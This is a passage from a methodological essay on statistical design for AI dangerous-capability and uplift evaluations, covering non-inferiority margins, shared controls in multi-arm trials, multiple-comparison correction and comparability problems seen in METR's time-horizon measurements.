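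Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit, so they set no non-inferiority margin. If they had set the margin at a doubling of the success rate, the trial would not have ruled out an increase that large, even with a one-sided test at 5%. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, and they call it underpowered.

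Other results suggest that the AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), though leaving out the rest weakens randomisation's protection against bias. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four separate tasks, because each reflects a distinct skill. Someone worried about missed hazards would also avoid the correction, because a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 would have pushed both cell-culture results further from significance.

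After seeing the results, they also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. In this model, AI multiplies success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper end, but the two intervals are for different quantities. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

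Hong and colleagues conclude that the average benefit per task was probably modest and below 2.6-fold. This comes much closer to clearing the models than "no significant difference" would, because it puts an upper limit on the effect. However, nobody had chosen 2.6-fold in advance as an acceptable limit, and a limit for one task may be too high for a whole process. A 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent steps would multiply to 2.7-fold, although the trial's own estimate for the core tasks is much lower. The result also applies to models that are now more than a year old.

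Ruling out a doubling would take a far larger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 500 people in each group for 90% power, or roughly 1,000 in total. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Seven of the studies were at least partly about worst-case misuse. Unless their tasks had higher success rates or they measured partial progress, most studies with about 110 participants could detect a large effect but could not rule out a doubling.

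The usual scientific caution about false positives can make missed hazards more likely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. A study with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level has only about 50% power at 0.5%. If the claim is that a model helps novices make a weapon, the study is then more likely to miss a real effect, and the same guidelines warn that underestimating AI can lead to complacency. The stricter standard would protect the public better if it applied to the opposite claim, that a model gives no dangerous help.

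### How developers combine their evaluations

The large developers use neither rule in its pure form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released on 1 September. It describes seven kinds of evaluation for chemical and biological weapons, which inform decisions on two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

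Five of the seven bear on CB-1. Two of these depend on people: sessions in which experts and non-experts try to get dangerous help, and an exercise in which biologists design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The other three are automated, and Anthropic had set "notable" scores for them:

| Automated evaluation | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
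| Long virology tasks, task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

There is no formula for turning these results into a decision. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model has reached CB-1, so it treats the model as though it has. This is the same reasoning as the all-clear rule, under which doubt counts against the model.

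For CB-2, Anthropic relied on the two human exercises and two other automated evaluations, and judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short, mainly because experts had noticed weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and few new ideas. Doubt did not lead to the same result here, though Anthropic still applied extra restrictions on advanced biology, which reduces the potential harm if its judgement is wrong.

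The summary of these findings includes neither a non-inferiority margin nor the probability of wrongly clearing a model. The notable scores are compared with the model's average score, without an allowance for sampling error. A model whose true score was exactly at the threshold would score below it by chance about half the time. A test that had to rule out a true score at the threshold would clear such a model at most 5% of the time.

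The crop-disease exercise was too small to show whether AI closes the gap in expertise. It had five teams, two with specialists and three without. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

Other decisions depend on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier. These are in effect non-inferiority claims, and they need a margin for each hazard because a model can be no more capable overall and still be better at one dangerous task. Small increases can also add up if each model is compared only with the one before it. If the test has enough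 items, five successive rises of 3 points would each pass a 5-point margin but leave the sixth model 15 points above the first. Comparing every model with the same fixed control would prevent this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a two-stage process. Every model it covers goes through automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", preset scores that suggest a dangerous capability may be present. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. Company leaders make the final decision.

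The framework does not set how many evaluations inform a decision, and the group weighs all the evidence together. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most alarms should be correct and most real hazards should trigger an alarm. The chapter on measuring capabilities gives no target for either.

OpenAI has nevertheless acted because it could not rule out danger, without waiting for proof. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the framework. A stated margin would let outsiders see what evidence would have ruled this out.

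### False alarms and a second test

The obvious objection is that people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. A developer who releases a model every month, runs ten uncorrected tests on each, and acts on any positive result would have about five releases a year with at least one false alarm. After a few investigations that find nothing, reviewers will expect the next one to find nothing too, and could dismiss a warning about a real hazard.

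Reviewers can also discount an alarm for sensible reasons. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people. Both criticisms are plausible, but if the test is too poor for a high score to raise an alarm, a low score should not count towards clearing a model either. A developer can decide whether the test is good enough to count before running it.

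The best reply to the objection is to run a small screen and then a larger test on new items. Suppose a team screens ten hazards with 400 items each and flags any rise that is significant at a loose one-sided 20% level. It then retests each flagged hazard on 1,200 new items at the 2.5% level and reports an alarm only if that test is also significant. If nothing has changed, each hazard has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm (20% × 2.5%), so the chance of any false alarm across the ten is at most 5%.

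With scores as variable as those in the coding example, the screen flags a true rise of 6 points about 97% of the time, and the second test almost always confirms it, so the two together miss about 3.5% of such rises. By the same argument as in the proof, a candidate with a rise of 6 points or more on any hazard passes the whole battery at most 3.5% of the time.

When nothing has changed, the team flags two hazards on average and uses about 6,400 items in all. A single round of tests with the same two error rates would need about 10,600 items. Almost 90% of harmless releases will produce at least one flag, so the team should treat a flag as a routine reason to collect more data. It should tell decision-makers only about confirmed results, because reporting every flag would cause the fatigue that the screen was meant to prevent.

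The calculation assumes that the items measure the hazard properly. A second stage can't catch a hazard that the screen missed because of a poor harness or badly chosen prompts, and adding more items would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. OpenAI treats the capability a model shows in testing as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it. Yet its framework lets the Safety Advisory Group stop the inquiry when no automated evaluation crosses its indicative threshold. The thresholds therefore need to be low enough to leave room for better prompts and tools, even if that sends more harmless models to the second stage.

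## Whether a shared control itself calls for adjustment

Three drug companies planned a late-stage trial in which each would test its own treatment against a shared control group. They argued that they should not have to correct for multiple comparisons, because they were sharing a protocol purely for logistical reasons, nobody would compare the three treatments with each other, and the results should be treated like those of three standalone trials. EMA, the European regulator, disagreed. It reasoned that sharing a control group would make the decisions about the treatments no longer independent, so it asked the companies to control the error rate across all three.

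Nguyen and colleagues report this confidential case without naming the companies. They found both arguments reasonable and ran simulations to measure the effect of the common control. Their results also matter for a battery in which several candidates share one baseline.

### How closely the comparisons are related

Suppose each arm has n participants, the control group has n₀, and outcomes vary equally in all groups, with variance σ². The estimated effect of A is A's average minus the control's average, and the same goes for B. The two estimates have only the control's average in common, so their covariance is the variance of that average, σ²/n₀. Each estimate has a variance of σ²/n + σ²/n₀. Dividing the first by the second gives

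correlation = (1/n₀) / (1/n + 1/n₀) = n / (n + n₀)

With equal groups, the correlation is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 when the control group is twice as large as each arm, and to about 0.31 under the √m rule with five arms. A control group half the size of each arm raises it to 2/3.

The correlation is also lower when the arms overlap only partly in time and each comparison uses only concurrent controls. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020) shows that the correlation is proportional to the share of controls that both comparisons use. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives an example in which a new treatment joins after 100 patients have entered each existing group. Of the 234 controls in each comparison, 134 serve both, so the correlation is ½ × 134/234, or 0.286. With one-sided tests at 2.5%,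 the FWER is 4.77%, compared with 4.94% for two separate trials. This small difference fits the finding of Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues that the FWER depends more on the number of comparisons than on when the arms join.

### Fewer trials with errors, more errors in each

Nguyen and colleagues simulated trials of three treatments that had no effect, with 150 people per arm and each treatment tested at the 5% level. A trial with one shared control needed 600 people, and a trial with a separate control for each treatment needed 900. In a late-entry version, the third treatment joined after 80 people had entered each of the other groups, so it shared only 70 of its 150 controls with the other two treatments.

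| False positives | Separate controls | Common control | Common control, late entry | Common control, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 14.0% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Average number per trial | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Sharing the control reduced the chance of at least one false positive but nearly tripled the chance of two or more. The average number of false positives stayed the same, so they were concentrated in fewer trials.

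This makes EMA's request look odd. Three separate trials would have had a higher FWER, and hardly anyone would have asked the companies to correct across them. EMA was right that a common control makes the decisions dependent, but this dependence lowers the FWER.

Howard, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials*, calculated how well the usual corrections limit the errors that sharing a control increases, using the case of two treatments. With separate controls, the chance that both treatments falsely look better than the control is 0.06%. With a common control and equal groups, it is 0.46%. Bonferroni reduces this to 0.18% and Dunnett's method to 0.20%, still about three times the level of separate trials. Holm reduces it only to 0.39%, because it tests the второй treatment at the full 5% once the first passes. Holm may therefore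 be a good default for limiting the chance of at least one false finding, but it gives little protection against two at once.

The shortfall depends on the number of treatments. With three treatments, Bonferroni correction brought the chance of at least two errors below that of separate uncorrected trials, as the table shows, but the chance of three errors was still higher than in those trials.

Correction can also cancel the power gained by sharing a control. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the total at 600 people and assumed that one treatment worked. Without correction, a shared control always gave more power than separate controls. With Bonferroni, this advantage disappeared at five treatments, where either design would detect the effect only about 55% of the time. With Dunnett's method, it disappeared at six treatments, or at eight if the control group was also enlarged by the √m rule.

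A company that joins the platform late does worse. In another scenario, the third company can pay for 300 patients. If it joins after more than 40 patients have entered each group and must correct for all three treatments, it has less power in the platform than in a trial of its own. Requiring correction whenever arms share a control would therefore give companies a reason to run separate trials, even though these would expose the public to at least as many false claims on average.

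Regulators have not settled whether a shared control itself calls for adjustment. FDA generally recommends no correction across different drugs, but wants sponsors to consider how the number of false positives is distributed, both when they choose a design and when they judge how persuasive its results are. In *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (2022), Molloy, White and colleagues argue that trials of distinct treatments should not have to correct, and ask regulators and journals for clearer guidance. EMA's *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022) promised a position on whether to control errors across a whole platform or for each comparison. EMA planned a draft for March 2024, but later warned in a presentation that it might take longer. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 paper whose authors, several of whom had served on EMA's biostatistics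 working party, wrote in a personal capacity that a common control does not necessarily require correction.

### One unlucky control run

The 20-comparison example shows why the errors tend to occur together. Suppose the released version and all five candidates have a true coding score of 76%, but the released version scores 73% by bad luck. The candidates still score 76% on average, so each leads by an average of 3 points. A lead of 4.4 points is significant without correction, and each candidate has about a 19% chance of reaching it, compared with the usual 2.5%. The chance that at least one candidate falsely looks better is about 66%, and the chance that at least two do is about 25%.

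This calculation assumes that half the variance in each difference comes from the released version's score, so the error in that score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The score would then be three or more points too low on about 3% of evaluations.

The same bad luck hides regressions. A candidate that is really 6 points worse at coding would appear only 3 points worse on average, and the chance of detecting the regression would fall from 77% to 19%. On a safety evaluation, if the released version happens to give more harmful answers than usual, all five candidates look safer than they are, and the team could miss hazards in several of them at once. If it gives fewer, the team may spend a week investigating five regressions that do not exist.

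Some low scores do no such damage. If the 400 items are harder than average, all six models lose points and the differences between them hardly change. To see which errors remain, we can split a model's result on an item into four parts:

result = model's ability + item's easiness + fit + luck

Fit is how well the item suits that particular model, and luck is the variation between attempts at the same item. When the team subtracts the released version's result from a candidate's on the same item, the item's easiness cancels. Pairing therefore reduced the standard error in the coding example from 3.0 to 2.2 points, removing almost half of the variance. Sharing items is an advantage, although it makes the models' scores correlated.

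The released version's own fit and luck do not cancel, and they affect all five comparisons. If fit and luck have the same variance for every model and are uncorrelated between models, the correlation between two comparisons is again 1/2. It can be higher if the candidates are checkpoints from one training run, because an item that happens to suit one will probably suit the others too.

With a correlation of 1/2, the chance of at least one false positive among the five coding comparisons is about 18%, compared with 23% if they were independent. The chance of at least two is 4.7%, compared with 2.3%.

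### Whether one false claim or several do the harm

Sharing a control does not change the average number of false claims, so whether sharing matters depends on how harm grows with the number of false claims. If two false claims do twice as much harm as one, sharing does not change the expected harm. This is roughly the case when an institute tests models from five companies and each customer relies on the result for a single model.

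Sharing a control helps when the first error causes most of the harm. For example, a developer who will release one candidate if any of the five improves on coding makes the same mistake whether one candidate falsely looks better or all five do.

Sharing a control is worse than using separate ones when errors do more harm if they happen together. Suppose a government agency will drop a safeguard if most new models beat an old one on a safety test. If the old model scores unusually low by chance, the agency could drop the safeguard for no good reason. Five separate baselines would make this much less likely. A company that keeps a second model as a backup has a similar problem, because the backup is useful only if it doesn't have the same fault as the first.

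A shared control therefore gives people who want to prevent any false finding no extra reason to correct. They would correct the five coding comparisons if these belong to one family, and could use Dunnett's method to correct slightly less. People who prefer to control the FDR should expect their false findings to cluster in fewer batteries.

Those who judge each question on its own can also leave the comparisons uncorrected, but they should not treat a second success as independent confirmation of the first. By Howard and colleagues' figures, if one treatment falsely looks better than a shared control, the other has about an 18% chance of doing the same, compared with 2.5% if each had its own control. This matters when a developer reports that two checkpoints beat the released version and concludes that its new training method works.

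To make two such results as convincing as results from two separate trials, Howard and colleagues would require each to have a p-value below about 0.012. In their example of a cancer trial, this threshold reduces power from 90% to 77%. Restoring it to 90% would take 1,680 patients, which is more than the 1,632 that two separate trials would need.

A hierarchical model has to treat the released version's error as common to all five differences. Otherwise it will greatly understate the uncertainty in their average. In the coding example, the average has a standard error of about 1.7 points, but five independent differences would give 1.0. People most worried about missed hazards have the most reason to care about a shared control, because one misleading baseline can hide a regression in every candidate.

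Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a team could control the chance of at least k false positives (the k-FWER) instead of the chance of at least one. One simple method gives each of m tests a p-value limit of 0.05 × k/m, which keeps the average number of false positives at or below 0.05 × k. At most 5% of batteries can then have k or more false positives, because a higher share would push the average above 0.05 × k. To control the chance of two or more false positives among 20 comparisons, the limit is 0.005, twice the Bonferroni limit. This suits a team that can tolerate one mistake but not several, though it doesn't reduce the error in the control itself.

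### Running the control again

A better control measurement reduces that error directly. In studies with people, this means a larger control group. Howard and colleagues calculated that the chance of two useless treatments both looking better falls from 0.46% to 0.27% when the control group doubles in size relative to each arm.

In an automated evaluation, the team can run the released version several times on the same items and average the results. If random variation between runs were the only source of error and each candidate ran once, R runs of the control would reduce the correlation to 1/(1 + R), which is about 0.17 with five runs instead of 0.5 with one. The unlucky score of 73% would then be one of five results, and if the other four averaged 76%, the baseline would be 75.4%.

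Running the control five times on each of the four evaluations takes 20 control runs, as many as 20 separate studies would use. The team would lose the saving from a shared control, but every comparison would use five control runs instead of one. For short questions with automatic scoring, this is probably worth the money. For agent tasks that take hours, a team might repeat only the evaluations that bear on a safety decision. As with any repeated look at the data, the team should fix the number of runs in advance and keep all the results.

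Extra runs don't reduce error that comes from the items. Suppose half of the released version's error in the coding example comes from luck between attempts and half from items that happen not to suit it. With five runs, the correlation between comparisons falls only to about 0.38, and the standard error of each difference falls from 2.2 to about 2.0 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave the correlation at 0.33.

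For some evaluations, the benefit would be even smaller. In the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of the GAIA benchmark, models passed or failed most tasks on all ten attempts. If the released version scores three points low on such an evaluation because the team drew too many tasks of a kind it can't do, it will score about three points low every time. Five nearly identical scores would therefore not show that the error is small. To reduce the error, the team would need new tasks, and would have to give them to the candidates as well as the released version.

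## When one control can serve many comparisons

More runs and more tasks make the released version's score more precise, but they don't make comparisons with new candidates fair. If the team tested the released version in January and tests new candidates in June with better tools, part of each candidate's lead comes from the tools.

One control can serve many comparisons when each candidate differs from it only in what the team wants to study. In practice, every model needs the same items, harness, effort and scoring. No model's training data can include the items, the baseline must stay the same, the data should come from the same period, and the control has to fit the question. The team can check each of these conditions, but some of the checks are weak.

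Much of the evidence on what happens when the assumptions fail comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

### The same items

In January, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes on the old set and 214 minutes on the new one, while the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's lead grew from 16-fold to 59-fold, although neither model had changed. A team that ran only GPT-5 on the new tasks and kept GPT-4's old score would have reported a 25-fold lead, which is wrong for both sets. The intervals around these estimates are wide, and METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

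A team that stores its results item by item can avoid this mistake by comparing two models only on items that both attempted in the same version. METR added 73 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, so about 115 of the 228 tasks had the same definition in both sets. Old results would still be usable on those 115, but the comparison would cover only about half the new set.

The other option is to rerun the control, which isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A team that wants to use the same control for several years should choose a model whose weights it holds, so that nobody else can retire it.

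### The same harness and effort

METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both frameworks. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria, apparently because its prompts and tools suited them slightly better.

A change of harness does not distort a comparison between two models if it affects both equally, but switching between Vivaria and Inspect may have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 differently. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 30% longer than o3's with Vivaria (122 against 94 minutes) and 110% longer with Inspect (164 against 78 minutes). Much of this difference could be noise, since the interval for Sonnet 4.5 with Inspect ran from 71 to 437 minutes. On the revised tasks, the three models that METR ran in both harnesses had almost the same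 time horizons in each.

To check, a team can run the control and one candidate in both harnesses and compare the candidate's lead over the control in each. If the lead changes, the old control scores are no use for the new harness. If it stays the same, another candidate's lead might still change.

Matching elicitation effort across models matters as much as matching software. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. A developer may spend weeks on this for a new candidate, then run the released version, which serves as the control, with last year's settings. Part of the candidate's lead will then come from the extra elicitation. The protocol can set the same number of hours and trial runs for every model, and the team can check for unequal elicitation by running the control with the candidate's prompts. If the control's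 score rises by 3 points, at least 3 points of the lead came from elicitation effort.

### The same scoring and analysis

A new grader is easier to handle than a new harness because the team can regrade stored answers without rerunning the control. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires identical rubrics in every condition and prohibits changing metrics during a study. If a change is unavoidable, researchers should report both the original and the revised analysis. A team can check for grader drift by mixing old control answers with new ones, hiding their origin, and seeing whether the old answers get the same grades as before.

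The statistical analysis is part of the scoring too. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in how it had fitted curves to models' success rates. The method penalised steep curves, so every curve came out a little too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made their time horizons too long. The mistake tended to shorten weak models' time horizons. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

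The mistake applied to every model, but it did not cancel out when METR compared them. If a correction cuts a candidate's horizon by 20% and leaves an old control's horizon unchanged, a threefold lead becomes a 2.4-fold one. A team that corrects its analysis therefore has to recompute the control's result too. This takes almost no work if the team has kept the raw results.

Human performance is a shared control for all the models METR evaluates, since every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take people. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

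Errors of this size affect some models more than others. If the longest tasks are shorter than METR thinks, the strongest models' time horizons would fall the most, because only those models complete those tasks. One correction for the noise would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Capping all tasks at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%. In a separate note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

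More human measurements would improve every comparison, so they are a good use of money. Until a team has them, it can rerun the analysis on only the tasks that already have human measurements and see which conclusions still hold.

### No leaked items

A comparison between a control and a candidate may be unfair even if both answered the same questions. If someone published the questions after the released version used as the control finished training but before the candidate did, the candidate may have learned the answers. All five candidates could share this advantage if they were trained on the same data.

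The usual check is to compare results on public and private items. METR did this for its own tasks, of which about 15% are public. When it excluded the public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, sometimes upwards. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

This is only weak evidence of leakage. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks about optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is especially good. All five are public, so removing the public tasks also removed a whole type of task. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. A fairer check would compare public and private tasks of the same type.

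The check would also need many items. Suppose half of the 400 coding items are public and half are new. Each half gives candidate A's lead over the released version with a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the difference between the two leads has a standard error of 4.4 points. For the check to detect leakage 80% of the time, the leakage would have to add about 12 points to A's lead on the public items. A's whole lead is only 5 points, so leakage could account for all of it and still go undetected. Keeping items private is much more effective than looking for leakage afterwards.

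### An unchanged and relevant baseline

Commercial models can change while keeping the same name. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues reported that what was supposedly the same model refused more often after an update that removed access to the earlier snapshot. The team should use fixed snapshots where a provider offers them. It can also run a small set of items on the control every week. A sudden jump in the score on those items is good reason to investigate, but a steady score doesn't rule out changes in how the model handles other items.

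Even a perfectly stable control group may be the wrong baseline for a given question, because a shared control group provides only one baseline. Suppose 10% of novices complete a hazardous task with ordinary internet search, 25% with an AI model that anyone can download, and 30% with a new model. The new model's 20-point gain over internet search shows how much AI as a whole helps, while its 5-point gain over the downloadable model shows what releasing it would change.

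Paskov and colleagues found that uplift studies use varied controls, including internet search, other software and human experts. One interviewee said that uplift is "always relative to something". Another warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which a steadily rising baseline hides a large change in total capability. Keeping both a fixed control and an up-to-date one would solve this, but would require a larger study.

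The same problem arises in automated evaluations. The released version of a model, with its safeguards on, is a suitable control when the evaluation measures what ordinary users will experience, but a poor one for a candidate tested with safeguards off, because the difference between the two would mostly reflect the safeguards.

### Control data from another period

In a platform trial, a concurrent control is a patient who entered the control group while the trial was enrolling patients for the drug. A non-concurrent control entered before or after that period. In *Considerations for Master Protocols Using External Controls*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish both from external controls, who were never in the trial. An external control is historical if the data come from an earlier time and contemporaneous if they come from the same time. A hybrid control combines external controls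 with the trial's own concurrent ones.

A released version that the team tested in January is a non-concurrent control for a candidate that arrives in June. A score that another company published is an external control, however recent it is. Chen and colleagues point out that non-concurrent controls at least share the trial's procedures, while external controls may not.

Concurrent controls matter less in automated tests than in medical trials, where patients and their care change from year to year. If a model's weights are fixed, the team also freezes the harness, the grader and every tool, and the tasks need no internet access, answers collected in January are as good as those collected in June. Concurrent controls still protect against changes that nobody noticed, such as a software update or a website that an agent can no longer reach.

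Studies with people are much closer to medicine. The following example has 100 participants in each group in each period. System B joins only in the autumn, by which time people have become better at the task even without AI:

| Success rate | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 30% |
| System A | 35% | 45% |
| System B | – | 40% |

Compared with the autumn control group, system B adds 10 points. If the team pools the two control groups, their average is 25% and B seems to add 15 points. The 5-point bias equals the share of control data from the spring (one half) times the trend between the periods (10 points).

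The bias also creates false positives. If B had no effect and 30% of its users succeeded, the pooled comparison would still show a 5-point benefit on average. The false positive rate would be about 15%, instead of the intended 2.5%. With 1,000 people per group, it would rise to about 82%, because a larger study measures the biased difference more precisely.

Trends can also hide hazards. If people working without AI do worse in the autumn, perhaps because they have lost practice, pooling makes the control group look too good, so B looks less helpful than it is.

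### When a period term removes the bias

System A was in the study in both periods, so its results contain information about the trend. A team can use them by adding a period term to the statistical model:

result = starting level + effect of the system + effect of the period

If C₁ and C₂ are the control group's success rates in spring and autumn, and A₁ and A₂ are system A's, fitting this model by least squares to equal groups gives the following estimate of the control rate in autumn:

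C₂ − ¼ × [(C₂ − C₁) − (A₂ − A₁)]

The bracketed expression is the control group's trend minus system A's. Both trends are 10 points in the table, so the bracket is zero, the estimate is 30%, and B's effect is correctly estimated at 10 points. If outcomes vary equally in all groups, the variance of B's estimated effect is 12.5% lower than it would be using the autumn controls alone.

Now suppose system A's success rate had risen only from 35% to 37%. Its trend would be 2 points instead of 10, the estimated control rate would fall to 28%, and B would appear to add 12 points. The period term removes the bias only if the trend is the same in every arm used to estimate it. Here, that means A's advantage over the control must stay constant.

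Trends that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another. Suppose practice doubles everyone's odds of success. A control group that started at 5% would rise to 9.5%, and an AI group that started at 50% would rise to 66.7%. These trends are equal on the log-odds scale, so a period term would work there. In percentage points, they are 4.5 and 16.7. The formula would put the autumn control rate at about 12.6% and understate system B's uplift by 3 points. An error of that size could matter where unaided success is rare, as in many studies of dangerous tasks.

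A team can test whether the trends differ, but the test is weak. With the success rates in the table, the difference between the two trends has a standard error of about 9 points, so the 8-point difference that biased the model's estimate would rarely be statistically significant. In *From Estimands to Robust Inference of Treatment Effects in Master Protocol Trials*, Qian, Yi and colleagues (2024) note that most published methods of adjusting for time trends depend on a correct statistical model. The risk seems hard to justify for a 12.5% reduction in variance. The gain may be larger in a long study with many overlapping arms, but more trends then have to match.

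### What FDA advises

FDA's 2026 draft on master protocols recommends that the main comparison use only concurrently eligible controls. These are people who entered the control group while the drug was available, met the drug's entry criteria, and could have received it. This excludes earlier patients and those who joined at the right time but at a hospital that did not offer the drug. The draft warns that trends can bias results and change error rates even when the analysis tries to adjust for them. A trial that shares its concurrent controls across comparisons still needs many fewer patients.

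Evaluators can apply the eligibility rule to individual items. If the released version can't process images, the team should compare it with a candidate on the text items only, because failures on image items would only confirm that the released version lacks that feature.

FDA allows the use of earlier controls in rare circumstances. They may be reasonable in exploratory trials or in rare diseases, where patients are so few that extra precision may be worth some bias. FDA asks why concurrent controls aren't enough, how much older data the sponsor will use, how far apart in time the groups are, how likely a trend is, and what assumptions are behind the statistical methods. The sponsor has to settle this with FDA before the trial starts. Otherwise, it could propose adding old data after seeing results from its own control group.

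For such cases, the draft suggests three kinds of analysis. The sponsor can adjust for calendar time and patients' characteristics, use a statistical model that gives old data more weight when they agree with the new, or link comparisons through a third arm, a method called network meta-analysis. In the spring and autumn example, B is 5 points behind A in the autumn, and A is 15 points ahead of the control overall. If A's advantage is again assumed to be constant, B is 10 points ahead of the control. With any of these methods, FDA wants additional analyses that use only concurrent controls or give them more weight. An AI team could follow this advice by publishing both figures side by side.

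A successful drug can also become part of the control treatment while other drugs are still being tested. FDA asks sponsors to get its agreement first, because the trial may then need to test whether a drug is no worse than the control instead of whether it is better, which would change the number of patients needed. The same thing happens in a platform battery whenever a developer releases a candidate and makes it the new baseline. Candidates halfway through the battery would then have some results against the old baseline and some against the new one, so it is simpler to let them finish against the old one.

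### People as controls

An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that keeping the treatment from the control group is much harder in an uplift study than in a drug trial, because people can easily get AI tools. The risk that the control group will use AI is especially high when it is allowed to use the internet, as in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with the tested system. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses an equally good tool, the control group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. If the control group is shared, this lowers the measured uplift of every system compared with it. The error is particularly dangerous in a non-inferiority test, because a study designed to rule out an uplift of 18 points could clear a system whose real uplift is 20.

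To keep AI help from reaching the control group, researchers have given participants restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitored AI use and kept the groups apart. Some also let participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI. But removing those people from the data can bias the comparison. If the participants who struggled most were the ones who used AI, the remaining controls are more able, on average, than the AI group.

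The *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and estimating the effect of actual AI use separately. In the example, the second estimate is 15/(1 − 0.25), which gives the correct 20 points. This correction works only if the secret tool was as helpful as the tested system and the researchers know how many people used one, which the guidelines suggest measuring with activity logs and screen recordings. They also recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled, so that a better layout doesn't count as uplift.

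The tested model may also change during the study. If an update makes it refuse more requests halfway through, participants in the same group receive different treatments. Paskov and colleagues observe that when the change reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison can remain valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. A platform is more vulnerable, because groups that finished before the update never used the new version. The team should get the provider to guarantee a fixed version for the whole study. Failing that, it should analyse results from before and after the update separately.

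Eligibility can also be complicated. Qian and colleagues give the example of SIMPLIFY, a trial that tested whether people with cystic fibrosis who were taking a new treatment could stop either of two older ones, hypertonic saline and dornase alfa. Each older drug had its own substudy, and people who took both could enter either. The investigators first divided these people equally between the substudies, then later assigned three quarters of them to the saline substudy because the other was filling faster.

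If 100 people take only saline and 100 take both drugs, an equal split puts 50 of the second group in the saline substudy, where they make up a third of the 150 participants. The later split puts 75 of them there, making up 43% of 175. If stopping saline affects the two groups differently, changing the split alone changes the average effect. Qian and colleagues recommend estimating the effect for all 200 people who could have entered the comparison, and weighting the results by the known probabilities of assignment. An uplift platform would need this approach if some participants qualified for both a biology and a cybersecurity substudy.

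### People who take part twice

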